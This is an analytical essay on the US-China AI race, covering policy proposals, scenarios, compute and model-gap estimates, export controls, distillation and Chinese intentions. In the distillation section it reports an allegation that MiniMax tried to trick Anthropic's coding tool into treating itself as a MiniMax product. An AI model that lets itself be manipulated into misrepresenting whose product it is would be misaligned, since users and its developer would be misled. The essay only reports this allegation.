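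In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described a coalition whose members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. It would start with democracies and admit less natural allies if they met its standards. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs, but it would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against abuse by its own government. These rules would also bind the United States, which is an improvement on the 2024 proposal, under which a country could join by backing the democracies' strategy. However, it is hard to see who would expel the United States if it broke the rules.

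Alexandr Wang and Marc Andreessen are more interested in winning than in what comes afterwards. Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI and works for the Pentagon. On 21 January 2025 he took out a full-page advertisement telling President Trump that "America must win the AI war", as Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported. In the accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, he asked for five things:

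- federal AI spending that goes less to algorithms and more to computing power and data
- a review of regulations that affect the AI workforce
- federal agencies ready to use AI by 2027
- cheap and plentiful energy
- safety rules tailored to each industry, along with tests of frontier models

Wang's company, Scale, sells data, so the first request would have suited it. He doesn't explain in the letter what the United States should do with its victory.

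For Andreessen, a venture capitalist, victory means that the world uses American AI. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, he called the fear of AI a moral panic. According to the summary in Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he sees the real danger as China using AI to control its population and spreading that model abroad, and his answer is "We win, they lose." Fortune (2023) reported his argument that whichever AI spreads around the globe will carry either American or authoritarian ideals. His partner Ben Horowitz made a similar case in April 2026, warning in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) that values encoded in Chinese models would shape how billions of devices treat subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

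Andreessen would therefore let companies build as fast as they can and let open-source AI spread without barriers, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. Aschenbrenner thinks open-sourcing everything would be a disaster because it would hand American superintelligence to the Chinese Communist Party. A country would want its rival's citizens to have its AI if AI works like a newspaper, but not if it works like a weapon. People who agree that America must win can therefore disagree about whether to give the technology away.

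### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 describes what a lead would look like. It assumes that by 2028 there will be a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's term for millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. At the time, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones.

In the good scenario, the US government stops Chinese companies from smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres. It also curbs distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and the gap is growing. If an American company makes a leap that year as large as Claude Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair their computer systems and make it harder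 for Chinese hackers to stay inside them. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese firms compete for customers only in a few autocracies. The lead attracts allies and talent, which help extend it, and gives Washington more influence over Beijing on AI rules and trade.

In the bad scenario, the US government leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China deploys AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does. Chinese hackers get into more essential infrastructure in America and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through the Global South, running older chips and cheap models that are good enough for many customers. China can spare those chips because American chips meet part of its own demand. Its leaders gain influence over every market that depends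 on the equipment.

In Anthropic's bad scenario, the United States still has the best models but loses ground because it adopts AI slowly, fails to secure its computers and lets China undersell it. The introduction refers to Chinese firms overtaking America, but the scenario does not go that far. Anthropic also objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. In Aschenbrenner's account, by contrast, a small lead in superintelligence could be decisive.

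Both scenarios depend almost entirely on whether Washington adopts the policies that Anthropic recommends. Anthropic doesn't include a scenario in which China catches up with its own chips despite tighter US controls, or one in which an American government abuses its lead, although Amodei had put democracies second on his list of worries only four months earlier. Anthropic also sells AI, so it would gain customers in the scenario it prefers. Its account of how cheap Chinese technology could spread is still plausible, and useful, because it doesn't assume a sudden and total victory.

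### Does China have to want conquest?

Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what China's leaders intend and allows that they might leave other countries alone even if they had superintelligence. He bases his argument on what they could do with it and on their record of detaining a million Uyghurs, crushing a free Hong Kong and threatening to take Taiwan. He thinks it would be reckless to count on the winner's restraint if the losers couldn't resist. Amodei similarly ranks China as the greatest concern because it combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

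Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 reply to Amodei, objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening anyone abroad. The left-wing magazine judges countries by their aggression instead, and finds the United States much worse than China. Its evidence includes the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 9/11 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. The distinction is a good one, but the article never mentions Taiwan, the obvious place to look for Chinese aggression, and a country's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do once nobody could stop it.

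Advocates therefore don't need to prove that China seeks conquest, since a modest chance would be enough if the result were irreversible. But a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States and cite the same wars. Ability alone gives each government a reason to fear the other, without giving a neutral observer a reason to prefer either. To justify the claim that America should be first, advocates have to show that an American government would be safer to leave in charge.

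The fear of permanent dictatorship inside China doesn't depend on Chinese ambitions abroad, but an American lead alone wouldn't remove this danger. If China reached the same level of AI two years after the United States, its government would still get its robot police, only two years later. To prevent that, the United States would have to keep such AI out of China for good or interfere in how China is governed. Aschenbrenner's settlement would instead guarantee noninterference in China's affairs, so it might protect Americans from the Communist Party but would leave the Chinese people under its rule.

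Amodei addresses this problem more directly. He wants the world to treat some uses of AI for surveillance, propaganda and conquest as crimes against humanity. He also suggests that autocracy might become unacceptable once powerful AI exists. This would do more for people in China, but Chinese leaders could reasonably see it as a plan to remove them.

### Why a state, and why the United States?

Aschenbrenner wants a state in charge of superintelligence mostly because of the danger of leaving it to companies. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and wouldn't need the cooperation of the company's staff because AI would have replaced most of them. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the most powerful weapons, and he thinks the same should apply to superintelligence. Amodei worries that it is unsafe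 to entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both.

The choice of the United States is practical, because it has companies at the frontier of AI. If error correction is what matters, a superintelligence in Japan or the Netherlands would do just as well, but neither country has such companies. American AI does depend on companies in both countries, and in South Korea and Taiwan, for its chips. Allies could use this dependence to bargain for a say in how the United States uses superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner counts them as one of the checks on its power.

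His own precedent is discouraging. In 1946 Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. A stronger partner can easily disregard an ally's veto once it no longer needs the ally's help. Allies that wanted a lasting say over superintelligence would have to keep control of something the United States still needed, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

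### Could an American monopoly entrench rulers at home?

Advocates mainly reply that American institutions have already passed a similar test. Aschenbrenner points out that the US military could seize power tomorrow but hasn't. He credits courts, the constitution, the separation of powers and generals who would refuse an illegal order. Elections let voters remove a government that abuses its position, and a free press helps them learn of the abuse.

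But Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to leave China without generals who can refuse orders, and a robot army that obeys perfectly would obey an American president too. Other checks also rely on people. A court ruling takes effect because officials carry it out. A president who loses an election has to leave, partly because soldiers and civil servants would not support an attempt to stay. Reporters learn about secret abuses from insiders, and there would be fewer insiders if AI did most of their work. A secret project would be even harder to check. Congress as a whole didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and neither did the vice president. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of any successor.

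*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also supports a government project, concedes that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and that traditional checks and balances were not designed for it. It proposes something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. This is a strange model for that purpose, because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

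Amodei has more specific remedies. He would let democracies use AI for national defence in all ways except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Existing law leaves gaps. The government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution, he thinks, and AI could use the recordings to work out where most citizens' loyalties lie. In June 2026 he proposed several new rules:

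- Fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures, and judges might hold an off switch.
- The government could not use such weapons inside the United States.
- Agencies could no longer get around privacy protections by buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies.
- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have access to AI as capable as the government's.

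These are the advocates' best answers, because they don't rely on a soldier's conscience. A weapon built to reject orders that a court has forbidden would provide some of the protection that a disobedient general does now. But the rules would have to be in force before a government had the power to ignore them, and in June they were still proposals. Competition with China may also work against such rules. Sherwood News summarized OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House as a message that America has to become more like China to beat it. OpenAI had listed the Chinese state's ability to marshal data, energy and talent quickly among China's advantages.

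Advocates can still argue that a Chinese monopoly would be worse than an American one. American judges rule against the government and American voters remove it, while the Chinese Communist Party allows neither. An American monopoly might lead to entrenched rule, but the party's rule is already entrenched. If the world had to choose between the two, this would be a strong reason to choose the United States, but it gives much less support to anyone having a monopoly.

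### What other countries would get

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. American elections and courts do little for them. Amodei's ban on autonomous weapons would protect people inside the United States, but he accepts that democracies may need such weapons against foreign adversaries, and people in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia have no vote on who counts as an adversary.

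Advocates say other countries would get a share of the benefits. In his 2024 essay, Amodei suggests that five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, developing countries should at least be substantially healthier than rich countries are today. In his dream scenario, their economies grow by 20 percent a year. He says it would be a terrible moral failure to leave them behind, but that none of this will happen by default. Aschenbrenner would have the coalition offer to share benefits and refrain from attack, but if its advantage were as decisive as he expects, nobody could make it keep those promises.

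Governments in poorer countries may not object to the scenario Anthropic warns about, because cheap Chinese models and data centres would give them a second supplier and more bargaining power. Anthropic wants the United States to move first by "locking in trusted American infrastructure", which would leave these governments more dependent on Washington. Anthropic responds that Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. That is a serious objection for citizens, but autocrats may want the technology for that purpose.

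American policy doesn't always follow the argument about democracy either. In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, justified exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by citing the need to win the AI race, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Neither country is a democracy. Amodei had such states in mind when he warned that undemocratic governments might seize the data centres on their territory and use the AI running there for their own ends.

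A gentler version of American leadership would depend on customers freely choosing American products. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, argued that people around the world will choose American AI as long as it is the best, according to Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025). Other countries could accept this kind of lead more easily because they could switch suppliers if the United States treated them badly. They would lose that protection if the American lead grew so large that they had no alternative.

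## How large is the American lead, and what is it worth?

Most analysts who measured the gap in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models about half a year behind the best American ones. The gap in computing power is much wider, and it isn't obvious that the United States is ahead in the everyday use of AI.

### The lead in models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch works out how long ago the best American model had the same score as the best Chinese model available that day. For example, a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024, which put China 14 months behind. That was the longest gap between 2023 and the end of 2025. The shortest was four months and the average was seven.

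Other estimates from 2026 vary more:

- January: Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Chinese models were six months behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company would match the best new American model in 6 to 18 months. Both figures appear in PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*, a check on a claim that President Trump had made three times that month.
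- April: Stanford University's yearly AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).
- April: Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a congressional committee that China lagged by "several months or more".
- October: The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 6.5 months, as Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports.

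Stanford's result differs from the others because it comes from a different kind of test. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7 percent. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero, but a 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Most questions people ask are easy for both models, so the two could nearly tie on Arena and still differ greatly on hard tasks. Heffernan also mentions a joint American and British assessment in which Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, performed significantly worse than the latest American models at hacking.

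The same scores can lead to different estimates of the American lead in months. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer depends on whether the Chinese model is compared with the American model scoring just above it or just below it. He prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and compare the lines. Neither method covers unreleased models. METR's findings at Anthropic came partly from such models, so the true American lead may be longer than any public index can show.

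Measuring the lead in months can also mislead when the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a seven-month lead was worth about 8 points. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, but Epoch AI puts that gap at 8 points too, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough guide to China's position. China may be fewer months behind than before but no closer in ability, because the best models now improve as much in four months as they used to in seven.

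### The lead in chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which came out in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Epoch made the estimate largely from satellite pictures. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch measured the cooling equipment and calculated how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the site could use. It checked that figure against the site's substation and backup generators, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Huawei's with the same electricity. That accounts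 for part of the 14-fold gap between the sites, and implies that Colossus 2 also has five to six times as much power.

Horinger's capacity quadrupled between March and August 2026, and Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Colossus 2 is growing as well, and Epoch doesn't expect the gap to close this decade. But comparing these two sites is a poor way to compare the countries, because China could spread its chips over more sites. The national gap is about half as wide. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

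China is furthest behind in making chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about a hundredfold. These figures compare companies rather than countries, since Nvidia sells to much of the world, but they suggest how China would fare if it had only its own chips.

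Chinese models are only half a year behind American ones, although the Institute for Progress thinks the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. That advantage would normally give it a 13-month lead, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings of compute. The lead would be that short because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of any given ability with less compute, so a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's models from about a year earlier. The institute attributes the fact that the actual lead is even shorter to distillation, which closes about half of the 13-month gap.

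Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China already has enough compute for frontier AI because it could use its cheap energy to run four or ten times as many weaker chips together. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China doesn't have those chips. Huawei will make perhaps 300,000 to 600,000 of its flagship Ascend 910C this year, and each is slightly worse for training than the H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* makes a similar point about electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it can't turn the surplus into AI without advanced chips and memory. Electricity might matter more later. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* presents the opposite view to Qian's, based partly on a Morgan Stanley forecast that American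 data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028.

### How China gets around the gap

The export controls of October 2022 were meant to keep the hardware gap wide, but Washington has since loosened them. On 13 January 2026, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* explains that exporters must show that the sales don't leave American customers short, and that the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States.

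The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress argues that making an H200 uses factory capacity that could make a better chip for an American customer, so the United States loses more compute from each sale than China gains. That argument holds only while factories can't keep up with demand, as was the case when the institute made the argument.

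By then Nvidia had made only about 250,000 H200s for China and was reportedly moving production to newer chips for American buyers. China has also become less willing to buy. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators told new data-centre projects with any state money to use only domestic AI chips. In May, Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

Smugglers have supplied China with many of the chips Nvidia couldn't sell there openly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. One route may run through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only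 $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which is often legal even when they couldn't buy the same chips. ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress forecast that this remote access will grow from the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China's total would nearly double over the same period, from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, with American designs providing about 65 percent of it. These totals are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at about 2.8 million. One writer counted chips and another worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need. Their results agreed closely, but they were confident in the answer only to within a factor of ten.

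### Copying the models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, needs fewer chips and is often legitimate. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) notes that developers use it to make small versions of their own models, and that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The dispute is over companies that distill a rival's model without permission.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says the six Chinese companies took billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations",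 which hide where a request comes from, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies also say MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' work, "not merely a supplement", and say the Chinese government probably knows about it. China denies the accusations. The advisory gives a lot of detail about which models the companies copied, but some of it is inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The mistake may be only in the dates. Still, the agencies' judgement that distillation is the core of Chinese AI rests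 on mostly secret evidence, and the Institute for Progress gives distillation a smaller role, estimating that Chinese companies would be 13 months behind without it.

The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A company can also prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, because copiers need to query a model to distill it. That would protect the lead during an intelligence explosion, when it mattered most, but the company would give up the income from selling the model.

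Theft of model weights would be worse for the United States than distillation. A distilled model is an imperfect copy that takes months to make, but a theft could erase a seven-month lead immediately, at least until the developer it was stolen from finished its next model. With a seventh of the compute, China could run only about a seventh as many copies of the stolen model. That limit would matter a great deal if the copies were doing AI research, but much less if one copy were enough to design a pathogen.

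### Have the controls worked?

The best evidence for the controls is that China is short of good chips and Chinese companies still want American ones. The smuggling of American chips suggests that they are hard to replace. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, software is a second obstacle, because the programs that developers need for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. Epoch therefore expects Chinese companies to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

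Critics reply that the controls have pushed China to replace American chips with its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China after tighter rules interrupted Nvidia's sales. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train new ones, while Chinese developers release open models that need less compute. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* emphasizes the case of Meituan, a food-delivery company that says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips and no longer needs imported ones to train at frontier scale. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's training claim is plausible. Even if it is true, training one large model is easier than matching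 the best American one.

China was also building up its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls are not the only cause of its progress. They probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy Huawei's chips. But Huawei's share of the Chinese market can rise while China as a whole falls further behind, because the market would be smaller without Nvidia. The controls have clearly limited China's compute. It is much harder to show that they have lengthened the American lead in models, since distillation and rented chips have offset part of the effect and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

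The value of export controls also depends on timing. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that America's advantage in chips decides the contest if an intelligence explosion comes within a few years. It accepts that China will be in a strong position if the explosion comes in the 2030s, although well-enforced controls on chipmaking equipment might delay China's independence in chipmaking until late in that decade. Expecting superintelligence in 2028 is therefore a strong reason to support the controls, but if it is expected in 2045, they may mostly benefit Huawei.

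### From better models to national power

A country can lead in a technology for years without gaining much power from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy, matters most. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools through American industry, which relied more on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

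The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a better model, building a useful product with it and getting people to change how they work. The last step can take decades. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the big gains came only after they rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for the same reason, especially where mistakes can kill people.

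Armies are slow even by this standard. The Pentagon begins to plan a budget about two years before it can spend the money, and it then has to test the equipment and train people to use it. Armies can also use good equipment badly. In 1940 France had tanks as good as Germany's, but many lacked radios and the army scattered a large part of them among its infantry. Armies can move faster when they are losing people every day, because they have more reason to hurry than in peacetime. Ukrainian units, for example, have modified drones within weeks to get past Russian jamming.

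If diffusion matters most, the United States may not be ahead. A panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that American companies stress breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" policy gives more weight to putting AI into existing industries. *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026) likewise argues that the two countries are following different paths to leadership. Chinese models are cheap and easy to download, and Heffernan notes that they often top the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But China's policy doesn't prove that AI has spread through its industries, and Ding himself has argued that China is worse at diffusing technology than its research record suggests. The security company Recorded Future (2025) thought diffusion would very likely decide who benefits most from AI, but couldn't tell which country had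 more of it.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* addresses the same problem for more advanced AI, with a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence. Even a government with the best AI could lose influence if allies came to fear depending on it, or if layoffs at home turned voters against the technology.

Money is one way a short lead could become a lasting one, because a company with better models earns more, buys more chips and builds still better models. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, by Epoch's count. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. RAND has a framework for judging when this kind of feedback makes a temporary lead durable, and warns that governments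 could overreact to a brief lead or overlook one that will last. The feedback is weaker if customers are happy with a cheap model that is six months old.

### Could superintelligence spread itself?

The diffusion argument draws on technologies like the electric motor, which could not redesign the factories that adopted it, as a superintelligence might. Aschenbrenner expects AI to arrive at companies as a "drop-in remote worker" that would join meetings, read files and use the same software as other employees. A company could then start using AI without reorganising first. The AI could also write the training manuals and fix the old software that would otherwise slow adoption.

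This reply is strongest for work done entirely on computers. AI companies can use a new model for their own research on the day they finish it, and a government could use one for hacking almost as quickly. Both uses matter a great deal to the case for a decisive advantage. The reply is weaker for tanks, hospitals and power stations, which also depend on construction, trials or permits. A superintelligence might produce an excellent plan for a new shipyard, but the nearby town could still block it by objecting. Some of these limits are political choices, though, and a government that felt threatened enough might override them.

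Suppose an American company finishes an AI in January 2027 that plans an army's supplies better than any staff officer, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August. The American lead is seven months. How much of it survives depends on how long each army takes to adopt the AI:

| Time to adopt | US army uses it | Chinese army uses it | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years in both countries | January 2032 | August 2032 | United States, by seven months |
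| Five years in the US, four in China | January 2032 | August 2031 | China, by five months |
| Six months in the US, just under five in China | July 2027 | Late December 2027 | United States, by almost six months |

China adopts the AI 20 percent faster in both the second and third cases. That is enough to reverse the American lead when adoption takes years, but it barely matters when adoption takes months, and the country with the better model stays ahead. So if the reply to Ding is right, a lead in models is much more valuable.

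Faster AI progress helps whichever army adopts AI sooner, even if the other country invented it. If progress doubled in speed in both countries but their armies adopted it no faster than before, the dates in the table wouldn't change, but each month of lead would be worth more. In the first case, the American army's seven-month lead would be worth about 16 points on the index, instead of about 8 at the rate Epoch measured. In the second case, China's five-month lead would be worth 12 points instead of 6.

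If only the American companies speed up, however, their lead measured in months can look almost unchanged while it becomes very hard to close. After a year they would be 22 points ahead instead of 8. Epoch's method would show a lag of only nine or ten months, because it measures how long ago the Americans had China's current score. But at its old pace, China would need 19 months to reach the current American score.

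Amodei would use some of the lead to slow down. If American companies stopped improving their models, an 8-point lead would last about seven months against a rival gaining 14 points a year, but only about three and a half against one gaining 28. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that they simply want a larger lead, and on that basis no lead would be large enough to allow a slowdown.

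## Is China racing to superintelligence, and who says it is?

People who say China is racing the United States in AI may mean that it wants to lead in AI, that it wants superintelligence, or that it would use superintelligence to dominate other countries. The Chinese government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead in AI. Some Chinese companies want superintelligence, but there is little sign that the government has made it a goal. Claims about what China's leaders would do with a superintelligence are mostly guesswork.

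### Leadership in AI

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that officials expected the industry to pass 1.2 trillion yuan, about $173 billion, in 2025. If officials still measure the industry the same way, China met the target five years early.

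President Xi Jinping told his ministers in January 2026 that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and called for a "whole-of-nation" effort to develop Chinese technology. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) adds that he also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, which had left computing power idle in state-backed data centres. These remarks sound more like those of a government managing an industrial boom than one that expects a decisive win or loss within a few years.

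American intelligence agencies agree that China wants to lead in AI. In their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Cipher Brief (2026) reports that the agencies also think China aims to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. A year earlier, they had already said China "almost certainly" had a national strategy for doing so, according to The News International's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*.

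The agencies' date is the one in China's own 2017 plan, so this part of the assessment reveals little that Beijing hadn't already made public. A country could also become the most influential AI power by selling cheap, useful models to most of the world. People who cite the assessment as proof of a race to superintelligence are claiming more than it supports.

### Does China want superintelligence?

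The fullest statement of current Chinese policy is the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, which does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The initiative's main purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, lift the economy and cope with an ageing population. It targets 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices among people and businesses by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI used at every level of the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer.

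China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI in a line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and a factory manager could read it as a call for software that handles many jobs. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and getting a technology like electricity a year early would not give a country a decisive strategic advantage.

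The heads of several Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by late 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, although Wu's speech is an exception.

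A Chinese company's ambitions are not necessarily those of the Chinese state. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably insufficient. Several leading Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, argue that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world, so they would not expect it to come from ever larger language models.

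This evidence is getting old, because the advisers formed their views before AI measurably sped up AI research at Anthropic, a development Chinese officials can read about too. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took it as the journal's own view, and the article did not call for a slowdown. Still, it shows that people close to the leadership are now thinking about the subject. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason both to fear one and to want to control it.

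### Money and chips

American technology companies are investing several times as much as their Chinese counterparts, and the difference is even larger among the companies that talk most about AGI. Transformer estimates Zhipu's total fundraising at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese state also has large sums available. Amadori and colleagues cite a 1 trillion yuan commitment by the Bank of China, but that money is for the whole AI industry and isn't necessarily funding superintelligence. Sheehan and other specialists have not seen the government try to gather the country's compute in one place, which a serious national project would have to do.

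Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want. China's treatment of the foreign chips it could buy is better evidence. Even before Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Chinese regulators had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips. A government that expected the race to be over by 2028 would have wanted every foreign chip it could get. Beijing accepted less computing power now in return for a stronger chip industry in the 2030s.

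Officials may have other reasons, such as fear that Washington will cut off supplies again or that American chips contain hidden controls. But these worries would matter much less to someone who thought the next two years would decide everything. Beijing doesn't seem to share Aschenbrenner's timetable, but it isn't indifferent to frontier AI, since Chinese companies have gone on renting foreign chips and using smuggled ones, apparently without much interference.

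### China's draft export controls

A secret national project would also hide its results, as the Manhattan Project did. Rendall and colleagues see nothing in today's AI competition like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models. But in early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, in case they gave away what they knew.

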